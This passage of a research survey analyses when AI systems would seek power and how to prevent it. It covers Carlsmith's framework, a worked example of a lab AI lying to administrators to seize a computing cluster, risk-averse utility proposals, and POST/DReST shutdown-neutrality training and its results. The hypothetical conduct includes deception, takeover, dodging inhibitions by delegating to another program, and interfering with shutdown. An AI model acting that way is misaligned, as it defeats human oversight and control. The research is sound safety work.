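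Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to runaway optimisation and suggest that models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain. They also suggest that models come to imitate their own recent actions, and the details favour this explanation. Maximising does not explain why a model that could take 325 units started at 15 and climbed by fives, lowering its reward with each step. The sequence looks more like the continuation of a number pattern. Maximising also fits poorly with GPT-4o mini's behaviour in the harvesting task, where it fell into a pointless cycle of taking two, three and four units while the stock sat at its maximum.

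Hiding the model's earlier moves could separate the explanations. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the tasks did not strictly require this history, so a model that drifted only because it copied itself should stop drifting, while one that defaulted to maximising should continue.

The experiments are modest evidence because the paper prints trials that illustrate failures but gives no overall failure rates, and because far more capable models now exist. The trials still show that a model can understand a limit, respect it for dozens of steps and then exceed it a hundredfold. An assessor who checks only that the instructions state the limit, or watches only the first 40 steps, would miss this failure.

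### Making large gains worth little

Pihlakas has argued for building AI systems around several homeostatic goals, on the grounds that a goal with an optimal range gives an agent less to gain from extreme behaviour. A more developed proposal relies on diminishing returns. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, so that a misaligned system would rather accept a small, likely payment than gamble on taking over the world. Their example of a suitable utility function, for wealth *w* in dollars, is

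$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

This function has diminishing returns and a cap of 1. An agent with this function prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Suppose the agent thinks a rebellion has probability *p* of winning it the universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. Its expected utility from rebelling is almost exactly *p*. If it thinks people would honour an offer of *x* dollars with probability *s*, it cooperates when *s*(1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>) is greater than *p*, which means

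$$x > -100 \ln\!\left(1 - \frac{p}{s}\right)$$

With *p* = 0.5, the required payment is about $394 if *s* = 0.51 and about $81 if *s* = 0.9. An agent that valued resources in proportion to their quantity would demand most of the universe in either case. If *p* is at least as large as *s*, no payment is enough, and Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal would not restrain a system sure of winning.

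Thornley and MacAskill expect real systems to have messy, context-dependent preferences, and think a general tendency to prefer likely, modest pay would be enough for the proposal to work. They considered paying AI systems in "points", which would cost nothing. But they saw a danger that a system could be risk-averse about points and still care about something else, such as paperclips, in a way that made rebellion worthwhile.

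An obvious objection is that risk-averse agents still want resources. Thornley and MacAskill agree that it might be better if they did not, but doubt that anyone can easily train this desire away, since many training tasks reward acquiring things. They would rather shape the desire than remove it. The objection still has some force, because risk aversion only discourages gambles. An agent that could take an extra $10 without risking anything else would take it at any level of wealth.

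More risk aversion can make theft more attractive. Suppose the agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With the formula's coefficient of 0.01, cooperating is worth 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With a coefficient of 0.1, cooperating is worth 0.51 and stealing 0.63.

Another objection concerns agents that care about more than pay. A risk-averse agent devoted to human welfare would give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes, so it might disobey an instruction that slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill think it might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. They therefore advise developers not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

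A commenter on Forethought's newsletter also worried that people would get no warning shots, because such a system would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that a system paid to reveal its misalignment would provide much the same warning without the damage.

### Whether the caution carries over

Developers can train a system only on small gambles, but the proposal depends on how it handles enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then raised the stakes by up to 98 orders of magnitude. Before training, the model chose the safe option 2% of the time at astronomical stakes. Training on worked examples raised this to about 70%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%. Adjusting the model's internal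 activity without retraining it gave 39%.

The increase from 2% to 70% is large, but Zhang and colleagues do not consider 70% reliable enough for a failsafe. If a system had three independent chances to rebel and a 70% probability of taking the safe option each time, it would take the safe option all three times with a probability of only 34%. Real chances would probably not be independent, which could raise or lower that figure for a given system.

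A follow-up, *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some of this caution depends on context. The researchers wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models to answer as if they had been given the description. They then changed the form of the decisions, for example by embedding a choice in a longer task or requiring the model to act through a software tool. For two of the models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, against 46% to 57% for versions trained on standard multiple-choice questions. For the other two, the question-trained versions did as well or better.

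When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options and let the question-trained models allocate money freely, the models often put the whole budget on the gamble. Their caution was something like a shard, active when questions looked like the ones in training. In these tests, too, the models mostly said what they would do in imagined situations, so the results are only indirect evidence of how a system would act with real money and a real chance to take more.

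The character training also had side effects. One of the trained models became too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference, and such caution makes a sure theft more attractive relative to an uncertain wage. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards over later ones.

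## Weighing weak or short-sighted motives against the cost of power

An agent that always prefers more power may still not pursue it if the preference is too weak. Many people would like more influence over their town but never go to a council meeting. An agent with many weak drives might be harmless for the same reason, but that depends on what we are comparing the drives with when we call them weak.

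### Weak compared with what

Suppose an AI system manages a laboratory and has drives to finish experiments, keep accurate records, calibrate instruments, answer messages quickly and save money. It could do better at all five if it controlled a computing cluster that the laboratory shares with its neighbours. But it would have to lie to the cluster's administrators to get control, and it also has an inhibition, which is a drive that counts against acts of a certain kind, in this case lying.

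If the system maximises expected utility, halving the strength of every drive, including the inhibition, halves the total for every option and leaves their order unchanged. For any positive number *k*,

$$kV(a) > kV(b) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad V(a) > V(b)$$

Weakening all of a system's drives equally doesn't change its choices. Weak drives keep it from seeking power only if its reasons against doing so stay strong, such as an inhibition, a dislike of effort, or another drive that conflicts with seeking power.

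### What has to be true before an agent seeks power

Joe Carlsmith, whose argument about existential risk Thorstad criticises, has since described this comparison in detail. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he concedes that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague. He lists three sets of conditions that an AI system has to meet before it "goes rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways its designers did not intend. He now argues that it isn't enough for some part of the system's motivation to favour power.

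The first set of conditions concerns agency. The system has to be able to make plans and judge them, and a plan has to drive its behaviour on this occasion. It has to stick to the plan long enough to carry it out. It also has to think of the power-seeking plan, which it may never do, just as someone sent to fetch coffee does not consider conquering the world to make sure of getting it.

The second set of conditions concerns motivation. At least one of the system's motives has to be about outcomes in the world, and those outcomes have to be far enough in the future for the system to gain power and then use it. These conditions are easy for an agent with many motives to meet, because only one motive has to satisfy them.

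The third condition is that seeking power must be the better choice overall. Carlsmith compares the agent's best power-seeking option with its best alternative. In his example, an employee could hack into her company's payment system, and she thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with about $10 million.

| What she weighs | What it covers in her case |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the alternative | How much she likes her job and her salary |
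| Ambition | How much she wants $10 million if she must live abroad under a false identity to keep it |
| Inhibition | How much she objects to lying and stealing |
| Aversion to failure | How much she fears getting caught |

As in Gallow's example of becoming a billionaire, the usefulness of money does not determine whether someone will pursue it. A person who wants the money badly might still stay in her job because she would miss her family, while someone who wants it much less might pursue it because he hates his job and has nobody to miss.

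### Five drives and a lie

The laboratory system's choice can be worked out in the same way, counting gains and losses from what it would have if it carried on as normal. If it gets control of the cluster, each of its five drives gains 2. If it fails, the administrators restrict its access and each drive loses 1. Lying costs it 4 whether or not the attempt succeeds. With a probability of success *p*, the expected gain to the five drives is

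$$5\,[\,2p - (1-p)\,] = 15p - 5$$

At a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is 2.5, which is less than 4, so the system doesn't lie. At 95%, the gain is 9.25, so it lies. Its motives are the same in both cases, but its choice changes when the chance of success passes 60%.

The administrators could therefore prevent the attempt without changing what the system wants, by checking requests carefully enough to keep its chance of success below 60%. Carlsmith calls this option control and distinguishes it from motivation control, which here would mean strengthening the inhibition. He points out that societies use both against crime, since they make crime difficult and teach children that it is wrong.

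A third approach is to improve the alternative. If the laboratory gives the system a legitimate share of the cluster that is worth 1 to each of its five drives, carrying on as normal is worth 5 in total. The system then needs a 93% chance of success before it will lie, assuming that seizing the cluster would still leave each drive only 2 better off than at the start. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's essay, doubts that this would work on a misaligned system, because he expects it to place almost no value on anything people would willingly offer. That is plausible for a system with one alien goal, but a system whose five drives came from ordinary laboratory work is easier to satisfy, because people can give it much of what it wants.

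The rule about scaling no longer holds if the system chooses with some randomness. In a common model, the system picks an option with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>), where *d* is the option's advantage over its rival. When lying has a 50% chance of success, it scores 1.5 lower than not lying, and the system lies 18% of the time. If every drive and the inhibition shrink to a tenth of their strength, the difference falls to 0.15, and the system lies 46% of the time. At a 95% chance of success, the same change cuts the rate of lying from 99% to 63%. Weaker motives therefore make this system's choices more random, which makes it more dangerous when its motives on balance weigh against seizing power.

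### How far ahead the drives look

So far the cluster has been useful at once. If success pays only after ten steps, and the system discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, the benefit shrinks to about a tenth. A failed attempt still costs it something immediately. At a 95% chance of success, the expected gain is now

$$0.8^{10} \times 9.5 - 0.25 \approx 0.8$$

This is well below 4, so the system declines again. It would lie only if the benefit were at most three steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step instead of 0.8, it would lie for a benefit up to 80 steps away.

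Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that care about the unlimited future, and he thinks many of the tasks people want done are too short for large-scale power-seeking to be useful. A system with ten minutes to finish some code may have no time to break into other computers, even if having them would help. But people also want help with longer tasks, such as saving for retirement or growing a company over five years. A long horizon could also arise by accident, for example if a system learns to avoid harm and takes that to include harm in the distant future.

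When drives differ in patience, only the most patient ones give distant rewards much weight. If four of the laboratory system's drives discount at 0.8 and the fifth at 0.99, a cluster that becomes useful after fifty steps is worth essentially nothing to the first four, but its expected gain for the fifth is still 1.1. That isn't enough to outweigh the inhibition, but an assessor who averaged the five horizons would miss the one drive for which the plan has any real value.

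A horizon of a given length also protects less against power-seeking as the agent gets faster, because the agent discounts the benefits of power less when they arrive sooner. An upgrade that cut the delay from ten steps to three would make the system lie, even though it would be no more patient or ambitious than before.

### Is taking over ever worth it?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, applies this reasoning to the most extreme form of power-seeking, taking over the universe. One of her goals is to have some good romance. She thinks taking over the universe would help if it required no effort or resources, but it would require so much of both that it isn't worth considering. Whether taking over best serves a goal therefore depends on how much it would help compared with the effort and resources required, and it is virtually never the best way to achieve a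 human goal.

She accepts that taking over would probably be easier for an advanced AI system than for her. But it would have to be enough easier to turn a laughable plan into the obvious one, and the usual argument doesn't establish how much easier it would be. She describes a future in which a superintelligent system tries to raise Amazon's market share, broadly within the law. People buy astonishing amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but killing everyone is never the system's best strategy.

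Grace makes a similar point about time. Someone who cares most about winning her current timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to improve at chess. People often have goals that reach years ahead, but rarely a hundred years, so there may be little demand for systems that plan much further ahead.

Defenders of the argument reply that people will keep asking AI systems to do harder tasks. Preventing all disease is already difficult, and winning an election becomes harder once the other side also has a powerful AI system placing its advertisements. Eventually, they argue, people will want systems that can achieve objectives harder than disempowering humanity. Such systems will have to find routes that nobody has thought of, and most of those routes will involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also say that a goal a few years away is far enough off to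 make seizing power worthwhile if a system could do so within one year.

The reply is strongest where the objective needs a great deal of power. Control of the world's laboratories would add little to Grace's romance but might greatly help a project to end all disease, so romance is a poor guide to how a system pursuing that project would choose. The point about time is also right, for the same reason that a faster laboratory system becomes more willing to lie.

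But the reply doesn't make the comparison Grace asks for. Even if a system can do something harder than taking over, taking over may not be the easiest way to achieve its objective. How hard it is to take over also depends on other people, who may get better at controlling AI systems and may have other systems to help them. For an agent with many drives, the hardest objectives matter most. If a system wants both to answer messages promptly and to end all disease, only the first drive resembles Grace's example of romance.

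Another commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* goes further and argues that even an easy takeover may not be worth attempting. A system that wants paperclips could sell its labour and buy an enormous number of them. Fighting for control would risk losing everything, and other AI systems would have reason to resist. The commenter adds that as takeover gets easier, the system may also gain less from it beyond what it could get by compromise.

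This argument assumes that AI systems can own things and that others will honour bargains with them, but people may not allow this. It also concerns only violent or unlawful takeovers, as the commenter acknowledges, so it does not cover systems that gain control gradually and legally. Lawful trade would still be a convergent means in Bostrom's sense, so an assessor who saw a system trading lawfully should not conclude that it had no interest in power.

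### When power is easy to take

Much of the older writing on AI risk makes this weighing simple by assuming a system with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger case, in which a superintelligent system can take over the world very easily and by many different routes. Fear of failure then hardly matters, and the system can probably find a route that none of its inhibitions forbids. It needs only to value having taken over slightly more than its best alternative.

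In the laboratory case, this would mean that the system was certain to succeed and could get control without lying. Its five drives would then gain 10 and lose nothing. Even if the drives were a thousandth as strong, the system would still take the cluster. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power has a similar basis.

Small changes to this extreme case can reverse the choice. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith returns to Bostrom's idea of a machine that takes over the world to make sure it has made its paperclip. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk that someone would shut the machine down and destroy the paperclip, it would be less attractive, because a machine already 99.9% sure of its paperclip would be less sure after accepting that risk.

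Competing motives can have the same effect even when a bid for power is certain to succeed. Carlsmith imagines someone who cares about spending the next week with his family and about making one paperclip. Taking over the world would let him check the paperclip as often as he liked, but he would have to leave home for a month of hacking and construction. He can easily prefer to stay home, make the paperclip and accept a little uncertainty about it. Assuming he could take over without leaving home would remove the conflict, but each such assumption makes the case more extreme.

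The appeal of power also depends on the condition of what the agent would gain. Someone might happily rule a flourishing kingdom, yet have no interest in one that he could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. An agent with many drives is more likely to face this problem, because it has more uses for things that a violent takeover would wreck. The laboratory system, for example, needs instruments, suppliers and people who send it messages.

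Carlsmith expects systems that are more likely to succeed to also be better at finding ways round their inhibitions, though the two are distinct. A system with a firm rule against lying might look for a plan that misleads people without meeting its own definition of a lie. It is more likely to find a way round the rule if it has more routes to try. If an inhibition has an independent 95% chance of blocking each route, it will block all of ten routes about 60% of the time, but all of a hundred routes only about 0.6% of the time.

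Real inhibitions need not work independently on each route. An inhibition against anything the administrators would object to blocks every plan that has to be hidden from them. Carlsmith suspects that designers with good control over a system's inhibitions could block most routes with a short list that included lying, manipulation, hacking and anything people would not approve of at the time. This depends heavily on the designers having good control, since a system may learn a narrower inhibition than they intended.

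Later in the same series, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that the motives that matter most for safety are those that reject rogue options as such. These motives apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes, and they need not resemble human virtue as long as they lead to safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. This standard is less demanding than giving a system exactly the right goals, and it suits agents with mixed motives, whose goals may be impossible to write down.

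### When many weak drives want the same thing

At a 95% chance of success, the expected gain from the cluster is 1.85 for each of the laboratory system's drives. It takes at least three drives, with a combined expected gain of 5.55, to outweigh the inhibition. An assessor who examined the drives one at a time would find each too weak to make the system lie and would wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

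Adding drives can make an agent more cautious, because the losses from failure add up as well as the gains from success. In this example, the expected gain for each drive is positive only if the attempt has a better than one in three chance of success. Below that, every additional drive is a further reason not to try. The same drives can therefore make a system cautious while its chances are poor and then, as they improve, motivate it to seek power more strongly than any single drive could.

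The gains add up in full only if the drives can share what the agent acquires. All five drives can use the same administrator's password, but an hour of computing used for calibration cannot also be used to answer messages. If each drive's gain per hour stays constant however many hours it gets, the system does best by giving every hour to the drive that gains most, and the other four add nothing to the cluster's value.

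Diminishing returns give an intermediate result. If a drive gains √*x* from *x* hours of computing, a system with one such drive gains 10 from 100 hours. A system with five such drives gives each one 20 hours and gains about 22 in total, so the 100 hours are worth more than twice as much to it, though not five times as much. Money, passwords and freedom from supervision all help with many things, but an assessor should expect drives to combine into the strongest motive for acquiring the ones that are not used up.

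### Plans that outlast the drive behind them

All these calculations assume that the system finishes what it starts. Carlsmith's condition about sticking to a plan often fails in people, who may, for example, resolve to go to the gym every day but not follow through. In an agent with context-dependent weights, the drive that led it to choose a plan may become inactive partway through, and another drive may lead it to do something else.

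Even a small risk of dropping the plan at each step adds up over a long plan. If the laboratory system needs ten steps to gain control, and has a 10% chance of dropping the plan at each one, it will complete all ten only 35% of the time. This lowers the attempt's chance of success from 95% to 33%. If abandoning an attempt partway is as bad for the five drives as failing, their expected gain is almost zero, even before any discounting, so a system that foresaw this would not begin.

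A system that did not foresee this might begin and then stop halfway. That is better for the administrators than if the system had succeeded, but it isn't harmless. The system may already have told its lie and obtained some of the passwords, and it may later use them to satisfy a different drive.

A system is less likely to abandon a plan for getting a resource when that resource serves several of its drives. Suppose each of the five drives is active half the time, independently from one step to the next, and the system continues a plan whenever at least one of the drives it serves is active. A plan that serves all five drives would survive ten steps 73% of the time, compared with about once in a thousand attempts for a plan that serves only one. When the interest in experiments fades, the interest in accurate records or in saving money is usually still active.

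Continuing also takes less motivation than starting. Before the lie, the system needs at least three active drives to outweigh its inhibition against lying. Afterwards, that inhibition no longer applies unless the next step requires another lie, so a single drive can be enough. An inhibition therefore often has the best chance of stopping a plan at the start.

If every step of a plan needs a fresh deception, an intermittent inhibition against deceiving is more likely to stop a longer plan. An inhibition that is active on only a fifth of steps, but stops the plan whenever it is active, lets a ten-step plan through 11% of the time. The system could avoid this by handing the remaining steps to a program that has no such inhibition. Carlsmith notes that a constraint against killing, for example, might not stop a system from designing another one to do the killing. An intermittent inhibition can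 prevent this only if it also covers delegation and is active when the system first thinks of delegating.

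## Finding what incomplete or indeterminate preferences still predict

The laboratory system's drives and its inhibition had definite strengths, so an assessor could always work out whether it would rather lie. Other comparisons may have no definite answer. Suppose an AI system runs a town archive and has one drive to preserve old documents and another to let people read them. An assessor wants to know whether it would rather spend a grant on a cold store or on a reading room.

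The assessor may simply lack information. If the system trades preservation against access at a definite rate that nobody has measured, watching it longer should reveal the rate. Until then, it makes sense to say there is a 70% chance that the system prefers the cold store.

If the system's preferences are incomplete, there is no exchange rate between its two drives to discover. If they are indeterminate, no single rate is correct, perhaps because training never made the system trade one drive against the other. In both cases the assessor can still estimate how often the system will pick the cold store, but that estimate describes its behaviour rather than a hidden preference.

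Slightly improving one of two options can help show whether an agent is indifferent between them or hasn't ranked them. Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences*, describe a consumer called Ann whose choices would imply, if her preferences were complete, that she was indifferent between a unit of one good and a unit of another. She should then always choose the first good once prices shift in its favour. If she doesn't, incomplete preferences may explain her choices better. In the archive system's case, one extra shelf in the cold store would settle the choice if the two projects were tied, but might not if they were unranked. The test doesn't distinguish incomplete preferences from indeterminate ones, but an assessor can use the same method of prediction for both.

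### The unanimity test

The method replaces the agent's single utility function with a set of them, written 𝒰. The agent regards option *A* as at least as good as option *B* only if every function in the set gives *A* at least as high an expected utility:

$$A \succsim B \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(B)] \ \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}$$

The agent strictly prefers *A* to *B* if every utility function in the set gives *A* at least as high a value as *B* and at least one gives it a higher value. If one function puts *A* ahead and another puts *B* ahead, the options are unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that such a set exists if the agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory apart from completeness, and the possible prizes meet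 a technical condition. They also proved that the set is unique in a well-defined sense, so an observer can't choose it freely to suit a forecast. For indeterminate preferences, the set contains every ranking that fits the facts about the agent.

Suppose any weight on preservation between 0.3 and 0.7 is acceptable for the archive system, with the rest on access. Each weight gives one utility function. An option's value changes linearly with the weight, so the assessor has to check only the two ends of the range.

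| Option | Preservation score | Access score | Value at weight 0.3 | Value at weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Rent more storage | 7 | 6 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Take control of the building's locks | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Take control of the locks, with 0.5 added to both scores | 9.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 7.4 |

If the choice is between renting storage and carrying on, every function ranks renting higher, so the assessor can predict that the system will gain this small amount of power despite the gap in its preferences. Widening the range of weights would not change the prediction, because renting is better for both drives.

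Taking control of the locks would protect the documents but keep many readers out. It is better than carrying on at a weight of 0.7 and worse at 0.3, so the system has no preference between the two and is permitted to do either. If we add 0.5 to both scores for taking control, the system still has no preference, because that option is worth only 4.6 at the lower weight, which is less than carrying on. If we add 1 instead, the value at the lower weight rises to 5.1, and the system prefers taking control. As *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) notes, people who think incomplete preferences can be rational typically accept that a large enough improvement will often settle a comparison.

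A system with a split may still take the locks, because habit, the order of the options or a random process may decide what it does. A small change can also turn a split into a prediction of power-seeking. The two options are equal at a weight of about 0.43. If further training ruled out every weight below that, the system would prefer to take the locks, even though training had added no new drive and no weight outside the original range.

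### Is not knowing what you want a reason to keep options open?

People who are unsure what they want often try to keep their options open. If agents with unsettled preferences did the same, the gaps themselves would be a motive for gaining power. The economist David Kreps gave the standard account of this preference for flexibility in 1979. He considered an agent that chooses a menu now and an option from that menu later. Under certain conditions, including that the agent never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it, the agent values menus as though it might turn out to have any of several tastes. The value of a menu *M* is then

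$$V(M) = \sum_s \max_{a \in M} U(a,s)$$

Here *s* stands for a possible later taste, and *U*(*a*,*s*) is the value of option *a* given that taste, weighted by how likely that taste is. For each taste, the agent counts only the best option on the menu, so a menu with two options can be worth more than either option alone.

Suppose the archive system can take over an empty building next door and use it as a cold store or as a reading room. By next year, it will have learned which one the town needs, and the two are equally likely. The right use is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, while leaving the building alone is worth 6. If the system had to commit to a use now, taking the building would have an expected value of 5, so it would leave the building alone. If it can take the building now and choose the use next year, taking it is worth 10, so being able to delay the choice gives the system a reason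 to take the building.

Now suppose that no new information is coming and the uncertainty is really a gap in the system's preferences. One utility function in its set gives the cold store 10 and the reading room 0, the other gives the reverse, and both give 6 to leaving the building alone. If the gap remains next year, the system will pick a use arbitrarily. With even odds, both functions value the takeover at 5, so the system prefers to leave the building alone, even though each function rates one use above leaving it alone. More generally, a system that expects its gap to last gains nothing by giving something up to postpone a choice, because it could toss a coin today instead.

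An agent may also have no reason to stay flexible even when the gap in its preferences will close. If next year's choice will depend on which drive training happened to strengthen last, none of the functions in the agent's current set gives it a reason to value that choice above a coin toss. The translator was worse off still, because keeping her booking flexible led her to pay two fees. An agent has a reason to keep its options open only if it expects its later choice to reflect something it cares about now, such as news about the town or conclusions from further thought.

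A system that is unsure what people value, but expects to find out, might want spare resources for that reason. It would also have a reason to avoid irreversible steps, including a takeover that destroyed things it might later learn to value.

### Preferences that leave shutdown alone

Elliott Thornley, who with MacAskill proposed making AI systems risk-averse, has also proposed deliberately giving them a gap in their preferences. He starts from a theorem about an agent that can prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions, including that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button as such. Under these assumptions, an agent reliably prevents people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably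 presses the button itself if it has the opposite preference.

An agent that does neither must therefore have no preference between the two. It could be exactly indifferent, but then any small improvement to one option would create a preference. A gap in its preferences can survive such an improvement. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes agents with preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a complete course of actions and events. A coin-collecting agent that satisfies POST would prefer three coins to two if both trajectories lasted five steps, but it would have no preference between three coins in five steps and one coin in two steps.

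Suppose such an agent is equally likely to be shut down early, with 4 coins, or late, with 9. By giving up one coin, it can raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%. An agent that maximised its expected number of coins would give up the coin, because that raises the expected number from 6.5 to 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.5. But among trajectories of the same length, giving up the coin leaves the agent with one fewer, 3 instead of 4 or 8 instead of 9. According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, the lack of preference between lengths will "plausibly" keep the agent from spending resources to shift probability between them.

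That caution is justified, because the gap alone does not rule out paying. We can represent the agent's preferences by a set of functions that each count coins and add a bonus *b*, positive or negative, for the longer trajectory. Paying then changes the expected utility by

$$(7.5 + 0.9b) - (6.5 + 0.5b) = 1 + 0.4b$$

This is positive if *b* is above −2.5 and negative if *b* is below −2.5. If a set leaves the two lengths unranked no matter how many coins each yields, it contains functions of both kinds, so the unanimity test permits the agent to pay. To rule out payment, the agent also has to compare gambles one length at a time.

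Philosophers disagree about how an agent with incomplete preferences should treat gambles. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* finds that some incomplete preferences can't satisfy both of two attractive principles, Negative Dominance and Independence. Negative Dominance says that if an agent prefers one gamble to another, it must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Independence, which is one of the axioms behind Dubra and colleagues' sets of functions, says roughly that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which one the agent prefers. An assessor who knows where an agent's preferences have gaps may therefore still not know how it will choose between gambles.

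### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and his colleagues train agents directly to be neutral, rather than relying on them to reason their way to neutrality. Their reward function, DReST, gives an agent less reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it can at each length.

The experimenters score both habits. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

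$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l \Pr(l)\, \log_2 \Pr(l)$$

In the first experiments, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to move around small grids, where they could collect coins and press a button that delayed shutdown. The agents learned to be both useful and neutral. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent splits its choices between the possible lengths of time before shutdown. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.47. Usefulness is the fraction of the maximum possible coins that the agent collects at each length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

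Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger networks and to language models. Using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, they trained grid agents that scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with a more conventional reward. They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and then gave them a kind of problem that had not appeared in training, in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

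| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | fell from 0.62 to 0.30 | fell from 0.59 to 0.01 |
| Llama | fell from 0.42 to 0.23 | fell from 0.53 to 0.00 |

The two columns suggest very different levels of safety. If an operator always takes the model's most likely answer, Qwen interferes with its shutdown on about 1% of prompts. If the operator samples answers according to their probabilities, as people often do with language models, it interferes on about 30%. The training clearly carried over to a new kind of problem, which is encouraging, but the 30% rate under sampling is still far from never interfering.

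Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse. In his example, a game lasts two steps, and pressing a button adds three more, which gives the agent time to collect both coins on the grid. If the short game yields one coin, an agent that picks each length half the time averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent presses the button and gets 2. Yet both get the maximum usefulness score, because it compares an agent only with others that had the same amount of time. Thorstad notes that adding coins to the long game can make the loss as large as we like. With two equally likely lengths, though, the neutral agent still collects on average at least half as many coins as the ordinary one.

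He compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not paying his taxes. The man ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how its actions affect how long it runs. The comparison describes the drawback fairly, but the design is meant to make the agent ignore that effect. The drawback is probably much smaller when people, rather than the system, decide how long it runs.

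Thorstad also doubts that the gap is necessary. His dog would prefer to eat something disgusting that he finds on a walk, but he drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem likewise concerns what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on could end badly, and an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply. In an agent with many drives, however, respect for people would have to be active when the request comes and strong enough to outweigh the other drives. POST would be most valuable in a system where that respect was inactive or too weak.

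Even perfect neutrality would remove only one of Bostrom's convergent means. If the coin-collecting agent finds a tool that adds a coin at every length and has no drawback, it will take the tool, because it prefers more coins to fewer at each length. If the tool is someone else's computer, POST gives the agent no reason not to take it. The agent might let people switch it off at any time and still gather as many resources as it could while running.

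### Does rationality require keeping one's goals?

Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, and Gallow found a bias towards this even in agents with random desires. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). Defenders of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality, because they want their thesis to cover agents with almost any goal.

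A critic of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* retells one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. Southan and his co-authors conclude that she never failed to take a means required for a goal she had at the time.

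The critic replies that Marian goes wrong on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and decides not to press the button. Southan and his co-authors anticipate this reply. They accept that agents normally shouldn't deprive themselves of means they will need, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal by the time it fails. The critic answers that an agent is irrational because it neglects a necessary means, whether or not it still has the goal when it fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the critic some support, since it defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends, without mentioning whether the ends last.

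The exception looks doubtful if we imagine Marian pouring away her only paint on the first day. Everyone would call that irrational, yet the wall ends up just as it would if she didn't press the button. The only difference is whether she will mind on the second day, and her goal was about the wall, not her future state of mind.

The argument works better for goals that matter to an agent only while it has them. In another example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops this goal on Monday night and turns down cake on Tuesday. Southan says that she fails by the standard of "the goal" but never by that of "her goal", though he admits that cake isn't the best case. If Ronya's goal is like an appetite, he seems to be right. People who expect a good dinner don't usually try to make sure they will still want it. But in an example from the same discussion, someone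 who cares about avoiding murder as Gandhi did would refuse a pill that made him indifferent to it.

One participant in the discussion puts the difference in symbols. Let *s<sub>t</sub>* be the state of the world at time *t*, *V*<sub>0</sub> the agent's present values and *V<sub>t</sub>* the values it will have at time *t*. The agent might maximise either of these totals:

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

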